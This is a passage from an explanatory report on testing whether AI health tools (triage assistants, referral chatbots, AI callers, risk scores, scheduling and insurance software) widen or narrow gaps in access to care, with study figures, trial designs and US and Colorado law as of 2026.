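Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 in every language, which suggests that it interpreted the symptoms correctly. To check this, Wong had Gemini translate the Japanese message into English and then give advice. It recommended the emergency room in 37% of answers, close to the 30% for the original English. The rate fell to 7% when the English message placed the patient in Tokyo and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and follows that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan.

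The controls support this explanation, but it is incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to location, the six rates should have converged once every patient was in the United States, but they still ranged from 40% to 97%. Perhaps the model associates writing in Chinese in America with having no regular doctor, though Wong did not test this. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no independent native speakers or medical professionals checked that the six messages were equivalent.

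People who have moved to another country are most at risk from such guesses. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco who doesn't mention where she lives might get advice meant for India. Wong proposes that the developer state the patient's location in the model's instructions, or that the assistant ask for it.

Some variation in medical advice between countries is legitimate. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, describe a chatbot for Indian women that lost marks on a standard test because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. They asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were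 divided. Bui and colleagues found no research showing which approach serves users better. Adapting answers to a patient's location rather than their language avoids part of the dispute, since Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico use different health systems.

Models may also answer medical questions less accurately in some languages. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested 14 models on the same medical questions in nine languages, with medical experts correcting every translation. Across all the models, average accuracy on questions with fixed answers was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu. The gap between languages was much smaller for the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their accuracy across Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 2 to 6 points below their accuracy in the other six languages, which have more digital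 text.

The choice of model can therefore matter more than the language. A health service that picks a free open model to save money could give Zulu speakers much worse answers, even if the model works well in English. Medical training alone doesn't solve this, since the three medical models in *HealMed* had gaps of 14 to 21 points. Training in more languages may help. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that small models trained on medical data in many languages improved by nearly 40% on average.

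Poor translation can distort such tests. Correcting the machine translations raised or lowered measured accuracy by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That is as large as the language gap for the best models, so a test that relies on machine translation could show a gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one. Exam questions are also much tidier than a worried parent's message, even when they are well translated.

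### Disability and other support needs

A telephone agent may not understand a person with a speech impairment, and a blind person may be unable to use an app that works badly with a screen reader. In *Public evaluations of AI-mediated healthcare*, Piispanen, Kauttonen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,151 people in Finland about AI care for people with diverse access and support needs. Older people tended to be more worried, and people who were more accepting of technology less worried. Wanting AI to be usable by everyone had almost no relation to being worried about it.

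The researchers also analysed comments from 117 people who had said they were concerned. Of these, 59% wrote about misplaced trust or misunderstanding, such as a user not realising she was talking to a machine. A third (33%) wrote about the need for a human being, and 16% mentioned AI failing to understand people, including those with speech impairments or a dialect. Because these percentages cover only people who were already concerned, they do not measure how common such fears are in Finland.

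The May 2023 survey records what the public thinks about people with support needs. It did not test any assistant or specifically seek out disabled people's experiences. It is useful for identifying what to test, such as whether users know they are talking to a machine and can reach a person when it misunderstands them.

### Plain language, speech, interpreters and human help

Piispanen and colleagues sensibly recommend plain language, several ways of communicating and access to a human, but their survey cannot show whether any of these changes what patients do. Bean and colleagues did not compare them either. The best-supported change in these experiments is asking the user more questions, which Breda and colleagues tested. Its proven benefit is a more accurate diagnosis.

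There is a strong case in principle for giving health advice in plain language. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an American survey, published in 2006, in which 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy, and argues that unclear advice can lead people to delay care or seek it needlessly. But simpler words may not be enough if people distrust the style. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, 64% of more educated participants preferred one of two chatbots, compared with 28% of less educated participants. Participants often thought short, firm instructions showed competence and found a chatbot that offered choices less credible. A developer who tests only whether people like the answers could therefore produce an assistant that sounds confident but gives bad advice.

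A voice interface lets people use an assistant without typing or reading, but it can exclude people whose speech the software does not recognise. An interpreter can catch misunderstandings that a translation program would miss, if one is available when the patient needs help. Passing the conversation to a human helps only if someone answers and can communicate with the patient. Each feature needs its own test, because a feature that helps one group may do nothing for another.

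Assistants may also help people talk to their doctors. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries of how they used language models while seeking care. One patient with stomach problems wrote about learning from a model to describe flare-ups and dietary triggers precisely, and another prepared three questions about a dental crown. This could help patients whom doctors tend to dismiss, but the diaries do not show whether the doctors' decisions changed.

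### A usability test

A usability test measures whether people make better decisions with the assistant. The evaluator should recruit people for whom the assistant might fail, including those with limited fluency in the local language, low health literacy, or a disability that affects sight, hearing, speech or understanding. Clinics and community organisations can help find people who would not join an online panel. Participants should use their own phones and any aids they normally rely on, such as a screen reader.

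The evaluator then randomly assigns people within each group to the assistant or to the method they would otherwise use. A developer who wants to know whether speech or human help works can also randomly assign some people to a version with that feature.

The tasks should resemble real use. Written cases don't suit people who have trouble reading, and others may copy the wording into the chat. A short video or a spoken story in the participant's own language avoids both problems. Some tasks should hide an emergency in a routine conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of three health chatbots on WhatsApp, includes a case in which a parent contacts a South African hearing service and reports signs of meningitis in a child who has had an ear infection.

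That parent was a computer simulation. *DischargeBench* (2026) also simulates patients, including a type with low health literacy who hides confusion by agreeing. Simulations cost little to run and can expose obvious faults, but they cannot replace tests with real people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the rate for real participants. Their scores also poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

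After each task, the evaluator asks the participant what they would do, how soon and where. Clinicians compare that decision with an answer they agreed on beforehand. Advice that is correct but leads to the wrong decision counts as a failure. The evaluator should report decisions that were too cautious separately from those that were not urgent enough. The transcript can show whether the person left out a symptom, the model gave bad advice, or the person misunderstood good advice.

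Suppose the test produces these hypothetical shares of correct decisions:

| Group | Usual method | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in the local language | 45% | 60% |
| Limited fluency | 30% | 40% |

The assistant helps both groups, but the gap between them grows from 15 points to 20. Detecting such a change takes many people, because the evaluator is comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in the gap, when about a share p of decisions are correct, the number needed in each of the four cells is:

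n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With p at 0.43, detecting a 10-point change requires about 770 people per cell, or about 3,100 in all if each completes one task. Detecting the 5-point change in the table would require four times as many. A clinic that cannot run a study this large can still learn a lot by watching 20 patients use the assistant and fixing what goes wrong, but it could not claim from that alone to have narrowed the gap.

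## Testing whether use leads to care

A correct decision in a usability test is only an intention. Someone who decides to see a doctor within two days may never call, or may find that the clinic has no appointments. To learn whether an assistant improves access, researchers have to track whether people get a referral, complete a medical test or receive treatment, and compare them with people who did not use the assistant.

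### A referral chatbot in England

NHS Talking Therapies is a free service in England for people with anxiety or depression, and most of its patients refer themselves. Some local services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. It collects contact details, checks eligibility and gives patients standard symptom questionnaires, then sends the answers to the clinician who will assess the patient. It has a much narrower use than a general health assistant because it helps people apply for care they have already sought.

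Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied how referrals changed when services adopted the chatbot, using data on about 129,400 patients at 28 services. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review on a mental health research blog, describes the design. The researchers counted referrals to 14 services in the three months before and the three months after each one launched the chatbot. They matched each service with another that had similar referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times but offered an ordinary online form, and counted its referrals over the same periods. This comparison controls for anything that affected both sets of services, such as the time of year or a national campaign, but not for other changes that happened only in the services with the chatbot.

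Habicht and colleagues reported that referrals rose by 15% in the chatbot services and 6% in the matched ones. The 15% seems to be a mistake. According to the Mental Elf's counts, referrals to the chatbot services rose from 30,690 to 36,070. That increase of 5,380 is 17.5% of the starting number and 15% of the final one. Referrals to the matched services rose from 30,425 to 32,240, an increase of about 6% of either number. The four counts add up to the study's total and reproduce its main test statistic, so 17.5% is almost certainly the right figure. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown only as fast as referrals to the matched ones, there would have been about 3,550 fewer, or roughly 250 fewer per service over three months.

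Referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities as a whole, and some groups saw larger increases:

| Group | Chatbot services | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

These percentages describe the number of referrals and don't account for how many people in each group needed help. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 White people with anxiety or depression referred themselves before the launch and 115 after it, while referrals from Black people rose by 40%. If Black people started at 50 per 1,000, they would reach 70, and the absolute gap would shrink from 50 to 45. If they started at 30, they would reach 42, and the absolute gap would grow from 70 to 73. The relative gap would narrow in both cases.

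The increase among non-binary people started from a very small number. Habicht and colleagues originally estimated the increase at 235%, and the margin of error around that estimate implies that only about 100 non-binary people had referred themselves to the 14 services in the three months before launch. A rise of 179% would then mean about 13 more people per service. Better record-keeping could account for some of them, because the chatbot asks for demographic details and may have recorded identities that staff or older forms had missed.

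To find out why minorities responded so strongly, the researchers analysed 42,332 comments that users left after completing a referral. NICE advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, and its *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies to pre-assess people* (2025) breaks the comments down by group. Gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human in 12.4% of their comments, compared with 8.9% for men and women. Asian and Black users mentioned realising that they needed help in 15.2% of their comments, compared with 10% for White users. These differences are modest, the average comment was only 51 characters long, and people who abandoned the chatbot left no comments.

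Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the matched services' online form did not involve a human either. The absence of a person therefore cannot by itself explain why the chatbot did better. Bisexual and gender-minority participants in *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, preferred to refer themselves because they could stay anonymous and avoid judgement, which a form also allows. Sin suggests that the chatbot's encouragement kept people going through a long list of sometimes upsetting questions. That would fit the results, but the study did not test it.

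The study has two further weaknesses. Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and NICE's assessors note that the researchers could not adjust for other changes a service may have made at the same time. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* describes both the chatbot and the study as the company's own work. Even so, referrals rose when services launched the chatbot, which is fairly good evidence that it brought in more people.

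### From referral to treatment

Sin questions what the extra referrals achieve. If a service has no more therapists than before, more referrals may only move the bottleneck from the application form to the waiting list. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times or in clinical assessments, but with only 14 pairs of services, they could have missed a moderate delay.

Limbic later gave NICE data from four services that had used the chatbot over about 18 months. These data follow patients into treatment:

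| | Referred through Limbic Access | Referred any other way |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 15,371 | 22,156 |
| Attended an assessment | 9,753 (63%) | 10,838 (49%) |
| Attended a treatment session | 5,620 (37%) | 6,185 (28%) |
| Treated, as a share of those assessed | 58% | 57% |

Limbic told NICE that its users were 1.81 times more likely to attend an assessment, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentage who attended was 1.3 times as high among its users as among other people. The last row, calculated from the others, shows that people who attended an assessment were about equally likely to go on to treatment whether or not they had used the chatbot, so its apparent advantage arose before the assessment.

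Part of that advantage may arise because people who finish a long questionnaire unprompted are more determined to get help than people referred by a doctor. Limbic also attributes some of the difference to the chatbot directing ineligible people elsewhere. The company did not break these figures down by ethnicity or gender, so it is unclear whether the additional Black, Asian and non-binary patients received therapy.

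A larger study has the same problem. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that the chatbot's users waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often. Some of the study's researchers had developed and sold the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for symptom severity, but NICE's assessors note that the study could not adjust for demographic differences between the two groups.

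NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025) allowed services to use Limbic Access and a rival, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, on condition that they collect more evidence. Clinical experts told NICE's committee that the key measure of access is now how many people go on to a course of treatment, rather than how many the service assesses. The *Committee discussion* puts the number who do at about 670,000 a year, or around 13% of people in the community with anxiety or depression. Even a large rise in referrals would therefore leave most of the need unmet unless services could also treat more people.

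The committee also worried about people who cannot use a chatbot, including some older people, people with little English and people in unsafe homes who fear that someone will see their messages. It concluded that these groups were unlikely to lose out as long as services kept their other referral routes. As evidence that older people can use the product, Limbic told NICE that 7.5% of its referrals came from people aged 60 or over. That figure needs to be compared with older people's share of other referrals and of the people who need treatment.

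### Text messages against a chatbot in Utah

In SCALE-UP II, a randomised trial in Utah, a chatbot reached far fewer people than a plain text message (Del Fiol, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2025, *Population-Based Digital Health Interventions to Deliver at-Home COVID-19 Testing*). The trial offered free home COVID-19 tests to patients of community health centres between December 2022 and August 2023. Of the 33,556 participants, 61% had no insurance and 54% were Latino. Everyone could take part in English or Spanish.

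The researchers first texted people to ask whether they had a smartphone. They randomly assigned the 2,117 who said yes to one of two ways of ordering. One group could order by replying "YES" to a text message. The other received a link to a chatbot that could explain why, when and how to test, and take an order at any point. The chatbot followed a fixed script and did not use a language model.

| | Text message | Chatbot |
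|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,066 | 1,051 |
| Replied, or opened the link | 625 (59%) | 309 (29%) |
| Requested tests | 555 (52%) | 174 (17%) |

Del Fiol and colleagues think the link was the main obstacle, since people may have feared fraud or had little mobile data. But it was probably not the only one, because if 59% of people had opened the link and then ordered at the same rate as those who did open it, only 33% would have requested tests. In *Engagement with a Chatbot-based Intervention*, Pierce, Bian and colleagues (2026) found from the chatbot's logs that 113 of the 309 people who opened it never got past the introduction. Only one person looked at the educational material, which was the chatbot's main advantage over a text message.

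The trial may exaggerate the difference, because everyone in this comparison had already shown they would answer a text from their clinic. By late 2022, most people also knew what a COVID-19 test was. A chatbot might do better with an unfamiliar decision, and a language model could answer questions that a scripted chatbot can't. The result still matters for assistants meant to simplify access, because people who already know what they want may need only a way to accept an offer.

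In SCALE-UP II, the researchers also offered half of the participants the chance to speak to a patient navigator, a community health worker who could help with practical problems. Among smartphone owners, the offer made no significant difference. Among the 31,439 people who had not said they owned a smartphone, 4.3% of those who got the offer requested tests, compared with 5.9% of those who did not. Only 19 of the 15,718 people with the offer asked for a navigator, so the conversations cannot have discouraged many people. Del Fiol and colleagues suggest that some people may have feared a call about their results, and propose offering a navigator only after a person has ordered tests.

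Requesting a test also doesn't mean that the person used it. The researchers planned to count tests used, but too few people answered the follow-up questions, and the response rate differed between the groups. They switched to counting requests before they looked at the effects. Of the 729 smartphone owners who requested tests, 195 reported using one. The true number is probably higher, because many people did not reply. The main results compare the tools across all patients, so they show which tool reached more people in a largely disadvantaged population, but not whether either tool narrowed a gap within that population.

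### Calls to Spanish-speaking patients

Patients can use a telephone agent without a link or a smartphone. In September 2024, WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, had an AI agent call 1,878 patients who were due for bowel cancer screening. It spoke Spanish to 517 of them and English to 1,361, and offered to send a home kit that checks for hidden blood in the stool. Bhimani, Baker and colleagues analysed the calls in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer*. Nine of the twelve authors work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent.

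Spanish speakers agreed to screening more often than English speakers. HealthLeaders reports that 15% of the first 455 Spanish speakers the agent contacted agreed, compared with 6% of English speakers. A summary by Simbo AI, a technology vendor, gives the final figures as 18.2% and 7.1%, which would be about 94 Spanish speakers and 97 English speakers. It also reports that 69.6% of Spanish speakers answered the call, compared with 53% of English speakers. Among people who answered, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers agreed, so the difference in answer rates explains only part of the difference in agreement.

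But both groups received AI calls, so the study cannot show how many people would have agreed if a person had called or if nobody had. Spanish speakers may have been keener because their clinics had rarely offered them screening in Spanish. That would be a good reason to call them in Spanish, but bilingual staff might have done just as well. WellSpan's Hal Baker told HealthLeaders that a sensitive AI that speaks the patient's language is better than a well-meaning person who can't. He may be right, and that is the relevant comparison for a clinic with no Spanish-speaking staff.

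Agreeing to receive a home test kit can prevent cancer only if the patient uses it, and a positive result then requires a colonoscopy, which an uninsured patient may be unable to afford. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) describes a clinic programme that counted completed tests, a later step than agreeing to a kit. The clinic told patients aged 45 to 49, in English and Spanish, that it would post them a kit unless they declined. A navigator called patients who had not returned the kit within 10 days, and every Spanish-speaking patient had a bilingual navigator. An evaluator could run the same programme with AI callers in place of some navigators and compare how many kits patients return.

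### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah lets AI systems prescribe. One company's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which another company, Nolla Health, uses AI to issue new acne prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A prescription without a visit could help someone who cannot take time off work or pay for an appointment. Whether it does depends on who uses these services and what they would have done otherwise.

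In the acne pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. These reviews can show whether the AI chooses suitable treatments, but not whether the pilot reaches patients who didn't already have a dermatologist.

For renewals, the best measure of access would be the share of days on which patients had their medicine. Researchers could calculate this from pharmacy records and compare it with the share for similar patients who renewed in the usual way. They would need to report the results separately for insured and uninsured people and for cities and rural areas. A renewal service can help only people who already have a prescription, so it would not help someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure. For acne, the state could ask each patient whether they had tried to see a doctor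 in the past year and what had stopped them, then check whether they collected the medicine. Counting the prescriptions issued would not show whether patients got their medicine or whether they had struggled to see a doctor.

### A trial that could settle the matter

The studies so far either lack random assignment or stop before treatment, and none follows each group from needing care to receiving it. A better trial would use a lottery to decide which services launch an assistant this year and which wait until next year. The two sets of services should then be alike on average, including in their enthusiasm for new technology. Randomising individual patients within a service would miss effects shared by all its patients, such as a longer waiting list or a telephone line with fewer staff.

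Every service would keep its existing referral routes. After SCALE-UP II, it would also make sense to give a third group of services something simpler, such as a text message that patients can answer with one word. If that worked as well as the assistant, the benefit would come from convenience, and services could get it for much less money.

Before the launch, the evaluators would draw a random sample of people registered with local family doctors and ask them to complete the symptom questionnaires the service uses. Anyone who scored above a set threshold would count as needing care, whether or not they ever contacted the service. The Limbic study could not count everyone who needed care because it used referrals, which leave out people who never contact a service. The evaluators would also record ethnicity, income, language, disability and internet access.

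The main outcome would be the share of people with a need who complete a course of treatment within a year. With participants' permission, the evaluators would get this from health records, avoiding the low response rates that forced SCALE-UP II to change its outcome. They would also record referrals, assessments and first sessions to see where each group drops out. The same records could show whether people in areas with the assistant make fewer visits for serious problems, which surveys about skipped visits cannot show.

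Records from one health system miss care that people find elsewhere. In *An AI-based chatbot to support health-related social needs among pediatric primary care*, Sezgin, Clarkson and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of a language-model chatbot that helps families in Ohio with food, housing, transport and money problems. They plan to randomise 100 parents and other caregivers. To find out about help from outside the health system, they plan to call the comparison group. They will also ask whether participants have used similar digital tools, since so many people now have a chatbot on their phones. The trial is a pilot, too small to measure effects on care reliably, and it admits only people who can complete surveys in English and own a mobile device. A trial of access would need to include people who don't meet those conditions.

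A full trial would be large. Suppose that about 13% of people with a need receive treatment, and that the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap between two groups. The formula for a usability test gives about 1,420 people in each of the four cells. People who use the same service tend to have similar results, so the evaluators must multiply this number by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

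Here m is the number of people from each group at each service, and ρ measures how alike those people are. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.01, a plausible but hypothetical value, the multiplier is 1.49. Each cell then needs about 2,115 people, which requires 43 services with the assistant and 43 without.

NICE's assessors counted 155 Talking Therapies services in England. About 40% already use Limbic Access, so such a trial would need nearly all of the rest. It would also need more than 50,000 completed questionnaires, because only about one person in six has a common mental health condition in a given week. The planned rollout of AI triage in the NHS App could be a better opportunity, if the NHS chose by lottery which areas receive it first.

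A cheaper version would use data that services already collect. The evaluators would count the people from each ethnic group who complete treatment and divide by the estimated number of local people in that group who need it. The estimates of need would be rough, but random assignment would tend to spread their errors evenly between areas with the assistant and areas without it. This version would miss traits that services don't record, such as having no internet connection, so it would still need a smaller survey of people who never asked for help.

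## Checking the systems that allocate appointments, programmes and coverage

After a patient follows an assistant's advice and contacts a clinic, other software may determine when she is seen, whether she gets extra help and whether her insurer pays. The assistant cannot correct those decisions, even if it gives everyone good advice. If an assistant brings in more patients but a gap in care stays the same, the evaluator should check these systems before attributing the gap to the advice.

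### A risk score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool.

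The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

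The bias came from what the software had learned to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work, mistrust and discrimination by clinicians. Spending was a poor proxy for illness because it also reflected how much care people had managed to get.

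To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real programme could not be expected to match this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software has to predict. They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

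| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the model was worse at finding the most expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures show that the scores improved, but they don't measure how many more Black patients received a nurse's help.

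Doctors had done little to correct the original bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the sickest of those patients would have produced 26.9%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that software is safe just because a doctor makes the final decision.

### Appointments and overbooking

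The scheduling program that KFF describes had a different fault. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two patients into the same slot. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) explains that software predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment and puts them in the overbooked slots or the slots right after. This reduces a combined measure of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

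Suppose each appointment lasts half an hour. If two patients who each have a 40% chance of not coming share a slot, both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 81% for two patients who each have a 10% chance. Pairing the patients who are more likely to miss appointments therefore causes less waiting overall, but those who do come may have to wait. Each of them has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there and, if they are seen in random order, a 30% chance of waiting half an hour, while a patient with her own slot might not wait at all.

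At the large specialty clinic in the study, Black patients were more likely to miss appointments, so the software put them into worse slots more often. Samorani and colleagues found that Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients; KFF gives the figure as 33%. Both figures measure time in the waiting room, not weeks until an appointment. But an extra hour at the clinic can cost an hourly worker wages and make her less likely to come back.

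The researchers changed the software to count the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest, instead of everyone's waiting time, so it could no longer save money by making one group wait. In tests on simulated and real data, this removed the racial difference in waiting times at a similar cost to the clinic. Methods that ignored race did not achieve both fairness and efficiency, so the repair depends on using race, which a clinic may be reluctant to do for legal reasons. A clinic could also try to prevent missed appointments, for example by having an assistant offer a new time to someone whose work shift has changed, but the study did not test this.

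### Insurance decisions

KFF's figure that 84% of insurers use AI or machine learning comes from a survey of 93 companies by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of American state insurance regulators. It covers any use, including detecting fraud, so it does not mean that 84% let software refuse treatment. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using AI for prior authorisation or exploring its use. But NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) puts the share "in production" at 29% for prior authorisation and 62% for deciding claims. These percentages may have different bases, but they suggest that much of the AI activity in prior authorisation was still being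 planned or tested.

None of these figures shows whether AI has made denials more common or more unequal. An insurer might use AI only to approve simple requests faster, which would help patients, or to pick out requests to refuse. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state insurance legislators, reports that 61% of physicians are concerned that AI is increasing denials or will increase them, but this figure doesn't measure denials. To find out whether AI treats groups unequally, researchers would need denial rates for patients with similar medical needs, broken down by race, income and disability, and a record of which decisions the software influenced.

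Denials in general clearly do harm. Carroll cites a KFF survey of patients whose insurers had denied claims, in which 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care and 24% said their health had declined. Few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's insurance, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorisation denials, and insurers overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered. So of every 1,000 denials, patients or doctors appealed 117, insurers reversed about 96, and 883 went unchallenged. Some of those 883 were surely correct, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but nobody can tell how many from the appeals alone.

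### What an auditor should ask for

Auditors should first ask for the target variable, which is what the developer trained the software to predict. For a score called "risk" or "need", it might be next year's spending, a missed appointment or an insurer's past decisions. A program trained on past decisions may repeat whatever was unfair about them.

The auditor also needs error rates for each group, measured against something other than the target. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. For insurance denials, independent clinicians could review a random sample of approved and denied requests from each group without knowing the insurer's decisions.

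The threshold turns a score into a decision, so the auditor should ask where it lies, who chose it, what happens to people on either side, and how often staff overrule the software. A small bias in scores can exclude many people if their scores cluster just below the threshold. The auditor can recalculate the results at other thresholds to see whether a different one would reduce the harm.

Finally, the appeal record should show how many people in each group received a denial, appealed and won, and how long the appeals took. This record can be misleading on its own. In a hypothetical example, an insurer denies 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and clinicians find that 200 of the denials in group A and 350 in group B were wrong. If 15% of the wrongly denied patients in group A appeal and win, compared with 8% in group B, the record shows 30 of them winning in group A and 28 in group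 B, even though group B had 150 more wrong denials.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 200 | 350 |
| Reversed on appeal | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 170 | 322 |

The groups have the same number of denials and almost the same number of reversals, so only the clinicians' review shows that nearly twice as many people in group B wrongly go without coverage.

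### Assistants that help people appeal

A chatbot can explain a denial letter, find the relevant clause in a policy and draft an appeal. ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about comparing insurance plans, claims, billing and coverage, according to OpenAI figures cited by KFF. No published trial appears to show whether such help leads to more successful appeals or more care.

The low appeal rate suggests that an assistant could help more people appeal, especially those who cannot pay for help. But the 81.7% success rate probably would not hold for the additional appeals, which may have weaker grounds. An assistant might also cite a rule that does not exist or miss a deadline. If well-off patients used it most, they would win more of the reversals and the gap in coverage could grow.

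A trial could randomly assign people with a recent denial to an assistant, a plain-language template letter or the insurer's usual instructions. Detecting a rise in the appeal rate from 11.7% to 16.7% would take about 760 people in each group, using the formula for counterfactual audits. The trial should also count reversals and treatments received, because an appeal that succeeds after the patient has given up on treatment does not improve her access. Comparing the effect on richer and poorer patients would need a much larger sample.

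### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the main federal protection is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal financial assistance. The regulation that implements it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. These provisions were still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in July 2026.

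The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, but the bias in Obermeyer and colleagues' study came from what the program was built to predict. A hospital that searched only for tools using race would have missed that program, although the program's use of age and sex should have alerted the hospital. Scheduling software probably isn't covered by this duty because it does not support a clinical decision, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic. A separate provision bans insurers that receive federal assistance from denying claims because of a protected trait, but allows them to refuse to cover care that is not medically necessary.

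Federal policy has moved away from requirements of this kind. According to KFF, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 shifted the focus from equity and algorithmic fairness to "minimally burdensome" rules. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 targets state AI laws. The Department of Justice set up a task force under this order in January 2026 to challenge those laws in court, and the order directs the Secretary of Commerce to restrict broadband grants to states with "onerous" laws. Both orders direct federal agencies and do not themselves repeal any state law or the Section 1557 regulation.

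Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026 and then in June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, in which organisations would have examined the risks of their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the new law.

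The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences important decisions, including those about health care and insurance. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. But the law exempts most health care providers and health plans from these duties because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers them. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such software, and explain its role if it helps decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to an older Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination count as compliant, and routine scheduling is generally exempt. The new duties would therefore have little effect on any of the three kinds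 of system described here, though Colorado's existing laws against discrimination still apply.

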